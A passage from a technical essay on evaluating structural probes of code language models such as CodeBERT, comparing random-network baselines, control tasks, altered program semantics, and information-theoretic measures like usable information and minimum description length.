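The AST-Probe computes its distances and construct labels from such differences, so the added context cancels. Only the labels for single tokens could depend on it. Some context will survive in practice, because real random layers aren't perfectly uniform and contain nonlinear steps after attention. But on this account we would still expect a random transformer to score much like its own embeddings, as CodeBERTrand does.

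Other experiments agree with this, though none tests it directly. Acs and colleagues found that hiding or shuffling the words around the target changed the accuracy of random transformers by less than one point but clearly lowered that of trained models. They infer that random transformers rely mostly on word identities, and they report that the scores match those of the embedding layers. In their results, however, the trained embedding layer of multilingual BERT scores about 80 when probed alone, compared with 73.5 once random layers are added. The random layers may therefore have scrambled the embeddings and made them harder to read, which a fair control is supposed to avoid.

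*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found something similar in current models. Its method looks for individual dimensions of the hidden states that respond to particular features of the text. Untrained versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral scored between 0.60 and 0.68, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained models and 0.50 for chance. The paper attributes the untrained models' above-chance scores to the embeddings, since similar tokens still have similar vectors after a random projection.

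The multilingual BERT experiment suggests that the architecture matters less than it seemed. Its random transformer reached 57.4 UUAS in English, 15.9 points above the chain, while Proj0 scored 10.9 points above the chain on a different set of sentences. A random transformer can therefore do well on the 2019 probe. But averaged across 11 languages, its lead over the chain was only 5.0 points, and it did worse than the chain in Arabic, Farsi, Indonesian and Chinese.

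It is unclear how much of the 57.4 comes from random mixing. Chi, Hewitt and Manning left out the embedding layer because it had been a weak baseline in 2019, but that baseline was ELMo0, which lacks the position information in multilingual BERT's layer 0. They also found that the random network scored about the same at every layer. If mixing produced most of the score, twelve rounds of it should give a different score from one, so the embeddings probably supply much of it.

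Putting the scores together shows which comparisons are missing. A dash marks a combination that none of the three studies reports.

| Vectors | 2019 probe, English (UUAS) | AST-Probe, Python (F1 × 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings without positions | 26.8 | – |
| Embeddings with positions | – | 35.7 |
| Random BiLSTM over embeddings | 59.8 | – |
| Random transformer over embeddings | 57.4 | 37.1 |

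ELMo0's lack of position information is the best-supported explanation, because Decay0 tests it almost directly. Separating the probe's effect from the architecture's would require running the AST-Probe on a random BiLSTM over CodeBERT's embeddings. If the score rose well above 0.37, random attention would explain why CodeBERTrand scores so low. If it didn't, the explanation would be that the AST-Probe gains little from this kind of context.

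The scale of the random weights is another untested factor. Doubling $\sigma$ quadruples the spread of the attention scores, so a token whose score is one standard deviation above the average would get about 3.4 times the average weight instead of 1.36 times. Two random networks with the same architecture can therefore mix context quite differently. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* varies this scale, and future work could do the same for CodeBERTrand.

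For the AST-Probe, CodeBERTrand is nearly the same baseline as CodeBERT-0, so beating both is not much stronger evidence than beating one. A random BiLSTM, or a version of Decay0 for code, would be a harder test because each vector would contain clear traces of the surrounding tokens. In `f(g(h(x)))`, for example, the first closing bracket would have a strong trace of `x` and the last a much weaker one, so the probe could tell them apart.

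Based on their results, Acs and colleagues decided against using random models as baselines, because a probe on them picks up little besides word identity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues for using them more, because an effect can be large compared with chance and still be no larger than in a random network. The two positions are compatible as long as researchers don't treat a random transformer as a test of everything a probe could do with context.

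The same paper lists other controls, such as randomising one block of a network at a time or probing checkpoints from partway through training. For CodeBERT, these could show which layers, or which stage of training, the tree depends on. Rotating the hidden states at random, which the paper also suggests, would be useless here because the AST-Probe's matrix $B$ can undo any rotation, so the trained model's rotated states would score as well as the originals.

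### Test items that a probe can memorise

A random network's score may come partly from words that occur in both the training and test data. If such a word always has the same label, a probe can get it right from the word's identity alone. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, looked for such items in 17 English datasets, where the probe labels a word, a phrase or a pair of them. The share of these items ranged from 3 per cent in a dataset of relations between nouns to 98 per cent in one for parts of speech.

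Ray Choudhury and Kalra then removed these items from the test sets and compared BERT and RoBERTa with randomly initialised copies. On 11 of the 17 datasets, the random copies lost more accuracy than the trained models. On a task that divides sentences into short phrases, a linear probe lost 12 per cent of its accuracy with BERT and 25 per cent with the random copy. They conclude that trained and random models score alike largely because of the datasets, and that even a simple probe can distinguish the models on the remaining items.

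The pattern did not hold for syntactic dependency prediction, where the probe decides whether two words are linked in the tree. On this task, the random copies lost slightly less than the trained models in both datasets. This is the study's closest task to rebuilding a tree, so the pattern may not hold for structural probes either.

Code probably contains more repetition than English. The pair `)` `:` appears in almost every Python function, and `break` has the same label every time. One could apply the filter to the AST-Probe by separately scoring adjacent token pairs that always had the same label in training. CodeBERT-0 should do nearly as well as the trained model on those pairs. If the controls did much worse on the rest, the average gap of 0.38 in Python would understate what training adds when the two tokens alone don't determine the label.

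## Can changing the labels reveal what a probe learns by itself?

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019, three years before the AST-Probe, to measure how much a probe can memorise. A control task gives each distinct word a random label that never changes. Filtering out the test items that a probe can memorise doesn't measure how much it can memorise.

### Random labels for tags and links

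Hewitt and Liang built one control for part-of-speech tagging and one for dependency links. The tagging task has 45 labels, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. Its control uses random tags, drawn at roughly the same frequencies as the real ones.

In the real linking task, the probe must identify the word that each word depends on. Because sentences differ in length, the control can't use fixed positions as random answers, so it randomly assigns each distinct word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. In both controls, a probe can only guess the answers for words that didn't occur in its training data.

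Hewitt and Liang trained probes on the first layer of ELMo, using about 40,000 sentences. Their simplest probe was linear for tags and bilinear (linear in each of two word vectors) for links. The others had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

| Probe | Tags, real | Tags, random | Selectivity | Links, real | Links, random | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
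| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

(The paper's text gives the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but that figure belongs to a version trained with dropout.)

On tagging, adding a hidden layer to the probe raises its score by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so comparing the two probes only on real tags would miss how differently they can behave. Even the simpler linear probe gets 71.2 per cent of the random tags right, so its simplicity does not stop it from learning labels by itself.

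Cutting the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its score on random labels to 80.6 and left its score on the real labels at 97.2. Dropout, the most popular way to limit a probe, made almost no difference.

The probes also made different mistakes. In names like "Environmental Systems Co.", the hidden-layer probe often tagged the word ending in "s" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the hidden-layer probe detected signs of "plural" and "proper noun" separately and combined them, which would mean it added a rule of its own.

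### A tiny gap with a large difference in selectivity

Hewitt and Liang also ran the tagging probes on Proj0, the untrained BiLSTM on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. The random scores below are the real scores minus the reported selectivities.

| Representation | Linear, real | Linear, random | Hidden layer, real | Hidden layer, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proj0 (untrained) | 96.3 | 75.7 | 97.1 | 95.5 |
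| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 97.3 | 92.8 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 97.0 | 88.2 |

With the linear probe, ELMo's second layer scores only 0.3 points higher on part-of-speech tagging than the untrained network, Proj0, but its selectivity is 31.4, compared with 20.6 for Proj0. Individual words are harder to recognise in the second layer, so a probe that tags equally well there must depend less on word identity and more on something that training put into the vectors. A small gap in accuracy therefore need not mean that the trained model lacks the property, because the control may have reached a similar score in a different way.

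I wouldn't conclude much from the size of the difference, though, because the two tasks need different information. A random tag depends on the exact word, while a real tag depends mostly on what kind of word it is. If a layer no longer distinguishes "Tuesday" from "Wednesday", the control task becomes harder, whether or not the layer has learned anything about the rest of the sentence.

The same table shows why a gap doesn't measure expressivity. For ELMo's second layer, the gap is practically the same with the linear probe (0.3) as with the probe that has a hidden layer (−0.1). Yet the linear probe gets 65.2 per cent of the random tags right, and the other gets 88.2 per cent. So the AST-Probe's gap of 0.38 in Python doesn't show how much that probe can memorise.

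In *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) compared the two measures on a task closer to the AST-Probe's. They trained RoBERTa models on sentences generated from a probabilistic grammar of English, so they have syntax but no sensible meaning. Their probe predicts how much the depth of the lowest common ancestor changes from one pair of neighbouring words to the next. The control gives each distinct word a random label of −1, 0 or 1.

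| | Linear, real | Linear, random | 16 hidden units, real | 16 hidden units, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 0.606 | 0.758 | 0.616 | 0.861 |
| Layer 6 | 0.803 | 0.608 | 0.815 | 0.653 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that selectivity and the gap to layer 0 agree because both favour the linear probe, but their evidence about the gap comes from the F1 of the rebuilt trees. In the accuracies above, the gap is almost the same for both probes (0.197 for the linear probe and 0.199 for the other), while selectivity at layer 6 is still higher for the linear probe (0.195 against 0.162). The random labels also get harder to predict towards the middle of the network as the real task gets easier, much as in ELMo.

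### Does the representation help with random labels?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the usual interpretation, that high selectivity means the representation encodes the property. This assumes that the score on random labels depends only on the probe, because no model could have learned those labels beforehand.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested the assumption on GPT-2 with two ordinary probes and a method of their own, which trains a prefix (a series of vectors placed before the text) so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag. They then repeated the control task on a GPT-2 whose parameters they had reset to random values.

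| Method | Trained, real tags | Trained, random tags | Reset, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 35.8 |
| Two-layer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 45.7 |
| Prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 7.7 |

Resetting GPT-2 lowered the random score in all three cases, so the score doesn't depend only on the probe. A trained representation can help with labels that GPT-2 was never trained on, presumably by making words easier to tell apart.

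The three methods also ranked in opposite orders under the two kinds of control. The prefix had the worst selectivity. But on the reset GPT-2 it got only 13.1 per cent of the real tags right, barely above the 12.6 per cent from always guessing the most frequent tag, so by that standard it learned the least by itself.

The untrained network in Hewitt and Liang's experiment made random labels easier for the probe to learn, but here it made them harder. One likely reason is that their network, Proj0, kept its trained word vectors and the reset GPT-2 did not. Whatever the reason, the score on random labels depends on the representation as well as the probe.

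The objection matters less when the experimenter compares two probes on the same hidden states, because both probes can use any help the representation gives. This doesn't apply to a prefix, which changes the hidden states. The objection is more serious when the experimenter uses selectivity to compare representations, such as ELMo and Proj0. A difference in selectivity may then only show how easily a probe can recognise each word.

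*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) raises a different problem with control tasks. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label. Memorising each word's label is therefore the best way to solve the control task, but not real tagging. Code has the same kind of ambiguity. An opening parenthesis can begin a call, a tuple or a grouped expression, but a control task would give it the same label in all three cases.

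### Control tasks in 2026

Researchers now often adapt the control to the shortcut they are worried about. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, copied hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning into a run where it had to answer immediately. They then trained a linear probe to predict which of these states led to the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so the probe might simply have learned to detect a state's position in the reasoning.

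One control gives all states at the same position a single random label. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate at that position. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe scored 0.836 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.615 and 0.552 for the two controls. Position therefore explains only a small part of the probe's performance.

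*Refit the Probe* (2026) includes a task with nested brackets, which is closer to parsing. Its control gives each sequence the full series of labels from another sequence. Probes trained on the real labels scored 100 per cent, while those trained on the swapped labels averaged about 24 per cent, the same as guessing from position. This rules out position as the explanation, but a probe that had learned to count brackets would produce the same result, because counting would predict the real labels perfectly and wouldn't help with labels from a different sequence.

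*Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, has a similar limitation. It assigns each test question a fixed random answer from A to D, so even a very powerful probe can't beat chance if its training questions don't include the ones used for scoring.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes how models count characters, omits control tasks on the grounds that memorising a label for each token wouldn't solve its task. That may be right, but it doesn't rule out the probe learning a rule instead.

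### Changing what the instructions mean

The new labels must also follow a rule if we want to detect a probe that has learned one. Jin and Rinard (2023) designed such a test in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, but it concerns what a program does when it runs rather than its syntax.

They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on 500,000 random programs for a robot on an 8-by-8 grid. The language has five instructions: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each program followed five pairs of grids that showed the world before and after the program ran. The training text never included the grids in between. Given new pairs of grids, the trained model produced a correct program 92.4 per cent of the time.

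As the model generated each program, probes predicted the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. The best probe scored 82.3 per cent, averaged over the three. But the hidden states might contain only a list of the instructions so far, and the probe might have learned to execute them. Random labels can't test this because they destroy the step-by-step structure such a probe would follow.

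So Jin and Rinard changed what the instructions mean. In the milder version, "turn left" and "turn right" swap meanings. In the other, all five instructions change, so that "turn right" moves the robot forward and "pick up a marker" turns it right. They ran the same programs under the new rules and trained new probes to predict the new results from the original hidden states. If the states contain only a list of instructions, a probe should learn the original and new rules equally well.

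| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse with the new meanings, and Jin and Rinard infer that the hidden states contain more than a list of instructions. But each probe kept most of its score, so the probes may still be doing much of the interpreting. The largest probe lost only 1.7 points when left and right were swapped. It could be executing the instructions, or reading out the robot's original path and reflecting it.

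Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, found two flaws in their own test. First, handling a marker doesn't move or turn the robot in the original language, but it does when all five instructions change, so there is more to keep track of and the task may be harder for any probe. Second, the model's input included the final grid, which showed the results of the original rules.

A fair change of rules, they argue, has to meet two conditions. Let $M$ be the original rules and $M'$ the new ones, and let $\mathrm{acc}(A, B)$ be a probe's accuracy on rules $B$ when the language model was trained on rules $A$. Then

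$$\mathrm{acc}(M', M') \ge \mathrm{acc}(M, M), \qquad \mathrm{acc}(M, M') \ge \mathrm{acc}(M', M).$$

The first condition is that the new rules are no harder than the old ones when the model has been trained on the rules the probe has to predict. The second is that they are also no harder when the model has been trained on the wrong rules. If both hold and the original probe still does better, part of its advantage must come from what the model learned.

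The new experiment used random programs, hid the final grid, and rotated the meanings of the three instructions that move or turn the robot. The rotation is symmetric, so neither set of rules should be harder to learn. At program lengths for which the training text had included the resulting grids, probes with one and two hidden layers scored about 48 and 51 per cent on the original rules, and about 12 and 15 points lower on the changed rules. This is better evidence than the first experiment gave, but it still leaves most of the score unexplained.

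Swapping only left and right now made no difference, which Jin and Rinard attribute to the similarity between the two sets of labels. The drop from the same swap in 2023 may therefore have been partly due to the visible final grid. The result also means that a fair test can fail to detect what the model has learned if the labels change too little.

### A control task for syntax trees of code

There appears to be no published control task for the syntax trees of code. The closest precedent is for English. Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, trained a linear probe to name the lowest phrase that contains two given words. In the control task, each pair of distinct words has a fixed random label. On RoBERTa, the probe got 84.4 per cent of the real labels right but only about 24.5 per cent of the random ones. The control task is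 hard partly because there are so many possible pairs, and a probe can't memorise labels for pairs that never occur in training. Arps and colleagues also rebuilt whole trees, but their only baseline for that was a randomly initialised BERT.

One could adapt this to the probe of Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado as follows:

1. For every two distinct tokens that occur next to each other, draw a random height and a random construct label, with the same frequencies as the real ones. For each distinct token, draw a random label for the list $u$.
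2. Look up these values in every program to make new lists $d$, $c$ and $u$.
3. Train a new AST-Probe on the same hidden states with the new lists, and compute F1 against the trees they define.

In `selected = element` followed by `break`, the three gaps between tokens have the real heights 2, 1 and 3, but the control might randomly assign them 1, 3 and 2. The first split would then fall inside the assignment, between `=` and `element`, and might be labelled `while_statement`. Any list of heights gives a binary tree, so the control has the same kind of output as the real task.

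Two details of the AST-Probe complicate this. A squared distance is the same in both directions, so `x` followed by `+` should have the same random height as `+` followed by `x`. Otherwise the probe would fail for a reason that has nothing to do with memory. (The earlier example with `x + x * x` still works under this restriction, with 4 for both orders of `x` and `+` and 2 for both orders of `x` and `*`, if ties go to the leftmost gap.)

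The labels are a bigger problem, because the probe scores each label by adding one term for each token. Suppose `x +` and `y *` have the random label A, while `x *` and `y +` have the label B. The first two pairs contain the same four tokens in the same roles as the last two, so each label's total score is the same over both sets. A therefore can't score higher than B on both of the first pairs and lower on both of the others. With fixed token vectors, the probe would get many random labels wrong however well it recognised the tokens. A second version would be worth running, with labels that depend only on the left-hand token, because such a probe could fit them much more easily.

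Comparing the control's F1 on CodeBERT's fifth layer and on its plain embeddings, CodeBERT-0, could have four outcomes:

| F1 on the random trees | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Low on both | The probe memorises little, so its real scores come mostly from regularities in the trees. |
| High and similar on both | The probe memorises a lot, but this alone doesn't explain why it does better on the trained layer. |
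| Higher on the trained layer | Training made token pairs easier to recognise, which may account for part of the gap. |
| Higher on the plain embeddings | The trained layer wins on real trees although it offers less to memorise. |

"Low" here would mean close to the score of a method that ignores the program and always predicts the same shape and the most common labels. The last outcome seems most likely, because random labels became harder to predict in the deeper layers of ELMo and RoBERTa.

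Random trees have no grammar to learn, so none of these outcomes would reveal a probe that had learned Python's grammar. To detect such a probe, one could follow Jin and Rinard and parse the same programs under altered rules, for example with `+` binding more tightly than `*`, so that `x + x * x` is grouped as `(x + x) * x`. A probe that parses from the tokens should learn these trees about as well as the real ones, while a probe that reads out CodeBERT's own grouping should do worse. The altered grammar would have to be as easy to learn as the real one and change enough trees to affect the results. Swapping two operators might also be as uninformative as swapping left and right, because a probe could read out the real tree and convert it.

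## If the source code already determines the tree, what does the gap measure?

A parser builds the AST from a program's text alone, and the same text always gives the same tree. The text therefore contains all the information in the tree, as do the plain embeddings, which identify every token and its position. This makes it odd to ask whether CodeBERT's hidden states contain that information.

In information theory, the entropy $H(T)$ is the average number of bits needed to specify a tree $T$ drawn at random from some collection. $H(T \mid X)$ is the number still needed by someone who knows $X$. Mutual information is the difference between them:

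$$I(T;X) = H(T) - H(T \mid X).$$

If $X$ is the source code, then $H(T \mid X) = 0$ and the text has all $H(T)$ bits. (English is less tidy. "I saw the man with the telescope" has two trees, and the words alone don't settle which one is right.)

The data processing inequality states that no computation can add to this. For any function $f$,

$$I(T; f(X)) \le I(T;X).$$

Layer 0 of CodeBERT already has all the information about the tree, and each later layer is a function of the layer below, so layer 5 can't have more. Yet the AST-Probe's F1 for Python is more than twice as high on layer 5 as on layer 0, so the gap can't measure an increase in the mutual information between the tree and the whole layer.

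### The case for bigger probes

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues follow this reasoning to an uncomfortable conclusion. They define the goal of probing as estimating $I(T;R)$, where $R$ is the representation and $T$ is the property, such as a word's grammatical label. The true probabilities are unknown, but a probe $q$ that assigns probabilities to labels provides a bound. The average number of bits it needs per label is

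$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathrm{KL}_q,$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_q$ is never negative and measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. So $H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$ never exceeds the mutual information, and a better probe brings it closer. On this view one should always use the most accurate probe available, because a deliberately simple probe just gives a worse estimate. They call the choice between "the representation encodes the structure" and "the probe learned the task" a false dichotomy.

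They still want a baseline, and they get it from a control function $c$, which turns the representation into something less informative. Theirs works out which word a contextual vector belongs to and then looks up a fixed vector for that word. The gain is

$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R),$$

which is the gap over an embedding baseline, measured in bits.

They estimated the gain for multilingual BERT in eleven languages, training 50 deep probes for each estimate and keeping the best. In English, the label on a dependency link has an entropy of 4.48 bits. Fixed word vectors from fastText, an earlier embedding method, left 1.00 bit of that uncertain, and BERT left 0.45. The gain is 0.55 bits, or 12.2 per cent of the label's entropy, the highest percentage among the eleven languages. For parts of speech, the estimated gain was negative in six of the languages.

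A negative gain is impossible in theory, and Pimentel and colleagues blame the limited training data. Their other control function points to the same problem. It gives each word an arbitrary vector of its own, which identifies the word just as fastText does, so in principle the gain should be the same. But for Finnish dependency labels the estimated gain rises from 0.10 to 1.15 bits. FastText vectors are similar for similar words, which makes them much easier to learn from. Writing out the estimate shows where such differences come from:

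$$G_{\text{measured}} = G + \mathrm{KL}_{\text{control}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{trained}}.$$

The two KL terms are the errors of the two probes. If both probes were perfect, these terms would be zero, and the gain would equal how much the rest of a sentence reveals about a word's label once the word is known. That amount is a property of English and does not depend on BERT. For code, it would be a property of Python. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that perfect probes can reveal nothing about representations, and suggest that future work measure how easily a probe can extract the information.

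Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the inequality but reply that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing". If every possible sentence were given its own whole number, that number would have the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's vectors do, but it would be nearly useless for predicting anything. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, largely concede the point. They write that the earlier analysis covered only the case of unlimited data, where there is no reason to use a pretrained model.

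*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) stays closer to the original goal by recommending controls as a way to choose probes that better approximate the mutual information. It argues that controlling the labels and controlling the representations are equivalent for this purpose if the control is random. In practice the choice can matter a great deal. In Li, Cotterell and Sachan's GPT-2 experiment, random labels and a reset model gave opposite rankings of three probing methods.

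### Moving information into the two vectors the probe reads

The inequality applies to all the vectors of a layer taken together. The AST-Probe predicts each distance from only two of them, and those two can gain information from other tokens through attention.

There are five ways to arrange three pairs of matching brackets:

| Sequence | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|
| `((()))` | `(` | `)` |
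| `(()())` | `)` | `(` |
| `(())()` | `)` | `)` |
| `()(())` | `(` | `(` |
| `()()()` | `(` | `)` |

If all five are equally likely, specifying the tree takes $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. Suppose a probe reads only the layer-0 vectors of tokens 3 and 4. In three of the five cases, these tokens determine the tree. In the other two, `((()))` and `()()()` remain equally likely, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. On average, $\tfrac{2}{5} \times 1 = 0.40$ bits remain, so the two vectors provide 1.92 bits.

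Suppose an attention layer then adds a trace of token 2 to the vector of token 3. Token 2 is an opening bracket in `((()))` and a closing one in `()()()`, so the remaining doubt disappears:

| Information about the tree, in bits | Layer 0 | After attention |
|---|---|---|
| All six vectors | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Vectors of tokens 3 and 4 | 1.92 | 2.32 |

The total hasn't changed. The layer has copied something from one place to another, and a probe with a narrow view benefits.

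Pimentel and colleagues assume that no two contextual vectors are exactly equal, which is plausible if we ignore rounding. Through this copying, a single hidden state would then identify the entire program around it. A layer-0 vector can't do this, since it depends only on its own token and position. So CodeBERT can outscore CodeBERT-0 without violating the inequality.

But copying doesn't explain why CodeBERT also outscores CodeBERTrand. Random attention mixes tokens too, and with unlimited precision its hidden states would almost certainly identify the whole program as well. Two neighbouring vectors would then determine the tree in both networks, the true gain would be zero, and the measured gap (if we measured it in bits) would reduce to

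$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{control}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{trained}}.$$

Under the mutual-information view, the entire gap would be estimation error. To make sense of the comparison with a random network, we need a kind of information that depends on how hard the vectors are to use.

### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of intercepted, encrypted messages. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with the enemy's plans as the decrypted one, since unlimited computation could recover the text. But the decrypted message is much more useful to anyone with limited computation.

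Their definition limits the observer to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed prediction functions, called a predictive family. The remaining uncertainty about $Y$ is the cost in bits of the best predictions the family can make from $X$,

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right],$$

where $f[x](y)$ is the probability that $f$ gives to the right answer after seeing $x$. Usable information is the reduction in this cost compared with predicting without any input:

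$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, this is ordinary mutual information. For smaller families the data processing inequality no longer holds, so computation can create usable information.

The AST-Probe's label classifier, for example, scores the two tokens separately, so it can't fit the labels from the earlier example, A for `x +` and `y *` and B for `x *` and `y +`. Suppose all four pairs are equally common. The two tokens determine the label, so their fixed vectors have 1 bit of mutual information with it. But the classifier can do no better than give each label a probability of ½, so the usable information is zero. If a layer of the language model had already combined the two tokens and stored the result along one direction of either vector, the same classifier could extract the full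 bit.

Usable information also gives a cleaner statement of the gap. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the functions that the AST-Probe can learn for construct labels, and let $h^0$ and $h^5$ be the pairs of vectors it reads at layers 0 and 5. For the label $c$ of a gap between two tokens, the difference in usable information is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h^5 \to c) - I_{\mathcal{V}}(h^0 \to c) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(c \mid h^0) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(c \mid h^5).$$

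Hewitt and colleagues show that the common practice of subtracting a baseline's performance estimates a difference of this kind, provided that one measures performance by cross-entropy. The AST-Probe's published scores fit only loosely, because F1 is not a number of bits and the ranking loss for distances doesn't define probabilities. (There is also a technical snag. Xu and colleagues require that a family can ignore its input and still make any prediction it is capable of. The AST-Probe's label classifier has no constant term, so it can't quite do this. But the prediction without input cancels when we subtract.)

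On this reading, the gap depends on both CodeBERT and the probe family. If the family contained only constant predictions, the gap would be zero because the probe would not use the vectors from either CodeBERT or the random network. If the family contained all functions, the gap would also be zero because the probe could compute the parse from either network's vectors. Between these extremes, the gap can be large. In Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment, adding a hidden layer to the probe shrank the lead of ELMo's first layer over the untrained network, which hints that the gap narrows as the family approaches the upper extreme.

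The AST-Probe's large gap therefore shows that the probe cannot parse code from just any representation. This is the part of Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado's claim that holds up best.

The answer depends on the choice of family $\mathcal{V}$, which Hewitt and colleagues treat as a hypothesis about how a model encodes structure. For the AST-Probe, the hypothesis is that squared distances between neighbouring tokens in some 128-dimensional subspace rank the heights of the tree. A low score on CodeBERTrand then means that its hidden states don't fit this hypothesis, but another simple family might fit them better. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), which uses the same theory to compare representations, similarly points out that a highly non-linear encoding can have a lot of total information but little that is usable.

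### Giving the probe the embeddings as well

The difference between two scores can still mislead if the trained layer and the baseline capture different information about the label. Suppose a label consists of two independent bits, and the embeddings reveal only the first while the hidden states reveal only the second. Each representation has 1 usable bit, so the gap is zero, even though the hidden states contain the bit that the embeddings lack.

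Hewitt and colleagues therefore give the probe both representations at once. If $B$ is the baseline vector and $\phi$ is the hidden state, conditional probing measures

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;\phi]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;0]),$$

where the brackets mean that one vector follows the other in a longer list, and zeros fill the empty half. With cross-entropy as the measure, this estimates the conditional usable information

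$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(\phi \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, \phi).$$

For the two-bit label the result is $2 - 1 = 1$ bit, as it should be.

With ordinary mutual information this refinement would be pointless. Pimentel and colleagues prove that their gain already equals the conditional version, because a contextual vector always determines its own word. But the word may become harder to extract in higher layers, and then the two measures come apart. Hewitt and colleagues tested this on ELMo with linear probes (in bits):

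| Property | Plain gap, layer 1 | Plain gap, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

For parts of speech, half of the apparent decline from layer 1 to layer 2 disappears when the probe also has the embeddings. For dependency labels, the decline shrinks from 0.18 to 0.13 bits. The same pattern appears for parts of speech in RoBERTa, where information that layer 0 can't supply remains usable much deeper in the network than the plain gap suggests.

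The AST-Probe's scores fall after the middle layers, perhaps because the tokens themselves, rather than the tree, become harder to read out. The probe would then miss easy cases such as putting `break` under `break_statement`. To test this, one could join each token's layer-0 vector to its hidden state at each layer, which gives 1,536 numbers, and compare the probe's score with its score on the same layer-0 vector joined to 768 zeros. If the score then stayed flat after layer 5, the upper layers would have lost only information that the embeddings can replace.

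Conditioning on the embeddings should rarely make the trained model look worse. A probe given both vectors can ignore the embeddings, so apart from training noise it does at least as well as a probe given only the hidden states. The plain gap over CodeBERT-0, measured in loss, is therefore a lower bound on what layer 5 adds for this kind of probe.

### Codelength as a measure of effort

Usable information is defined by the best function in the family, however many examples it takes to find it. Two representations can allow the same final accuracy even when a probe needs a thousand times more training data on one than on the other. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, use a score that also reflects how much data the probe needs.

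They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. In the online code, she sends a first small block of labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. If there are $K$ possible labels and the blocks end at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S$, the total length is

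$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples.

Suppose eight labels, each with two possible values, are sent in blocks of two, two and four. The first two labels take 1 bit each. If the probe gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 on the second block and 0.95 on the third, those labels take about 0.32 and 0.07 bits each, for a total of about 2.9 bits. A probe that learns more slowly might still be at chance on the second block and reach 0.8 on the third, for a total of about 5.3 bits. Both probes could be equally accurate after training on all eight labels.

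Voita and Titov also use a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe itself along with the labels, so that a probe with more complicated weights costs more. They applied both codes to ELMo and to a version with random weights above the trained embedding layer, much like Proj0. The probe had to name the dependency between two given words or the type of a given phrase. Lengths are in kilobits, and both contextual rows are for layer 1:

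| Task and representation | Accuracy (%) | Online code | Variational code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies, embeddings | 80.9 | 175 | 158 |
| Dependencies, random ELMo | 90.3 | 106 | 103 |
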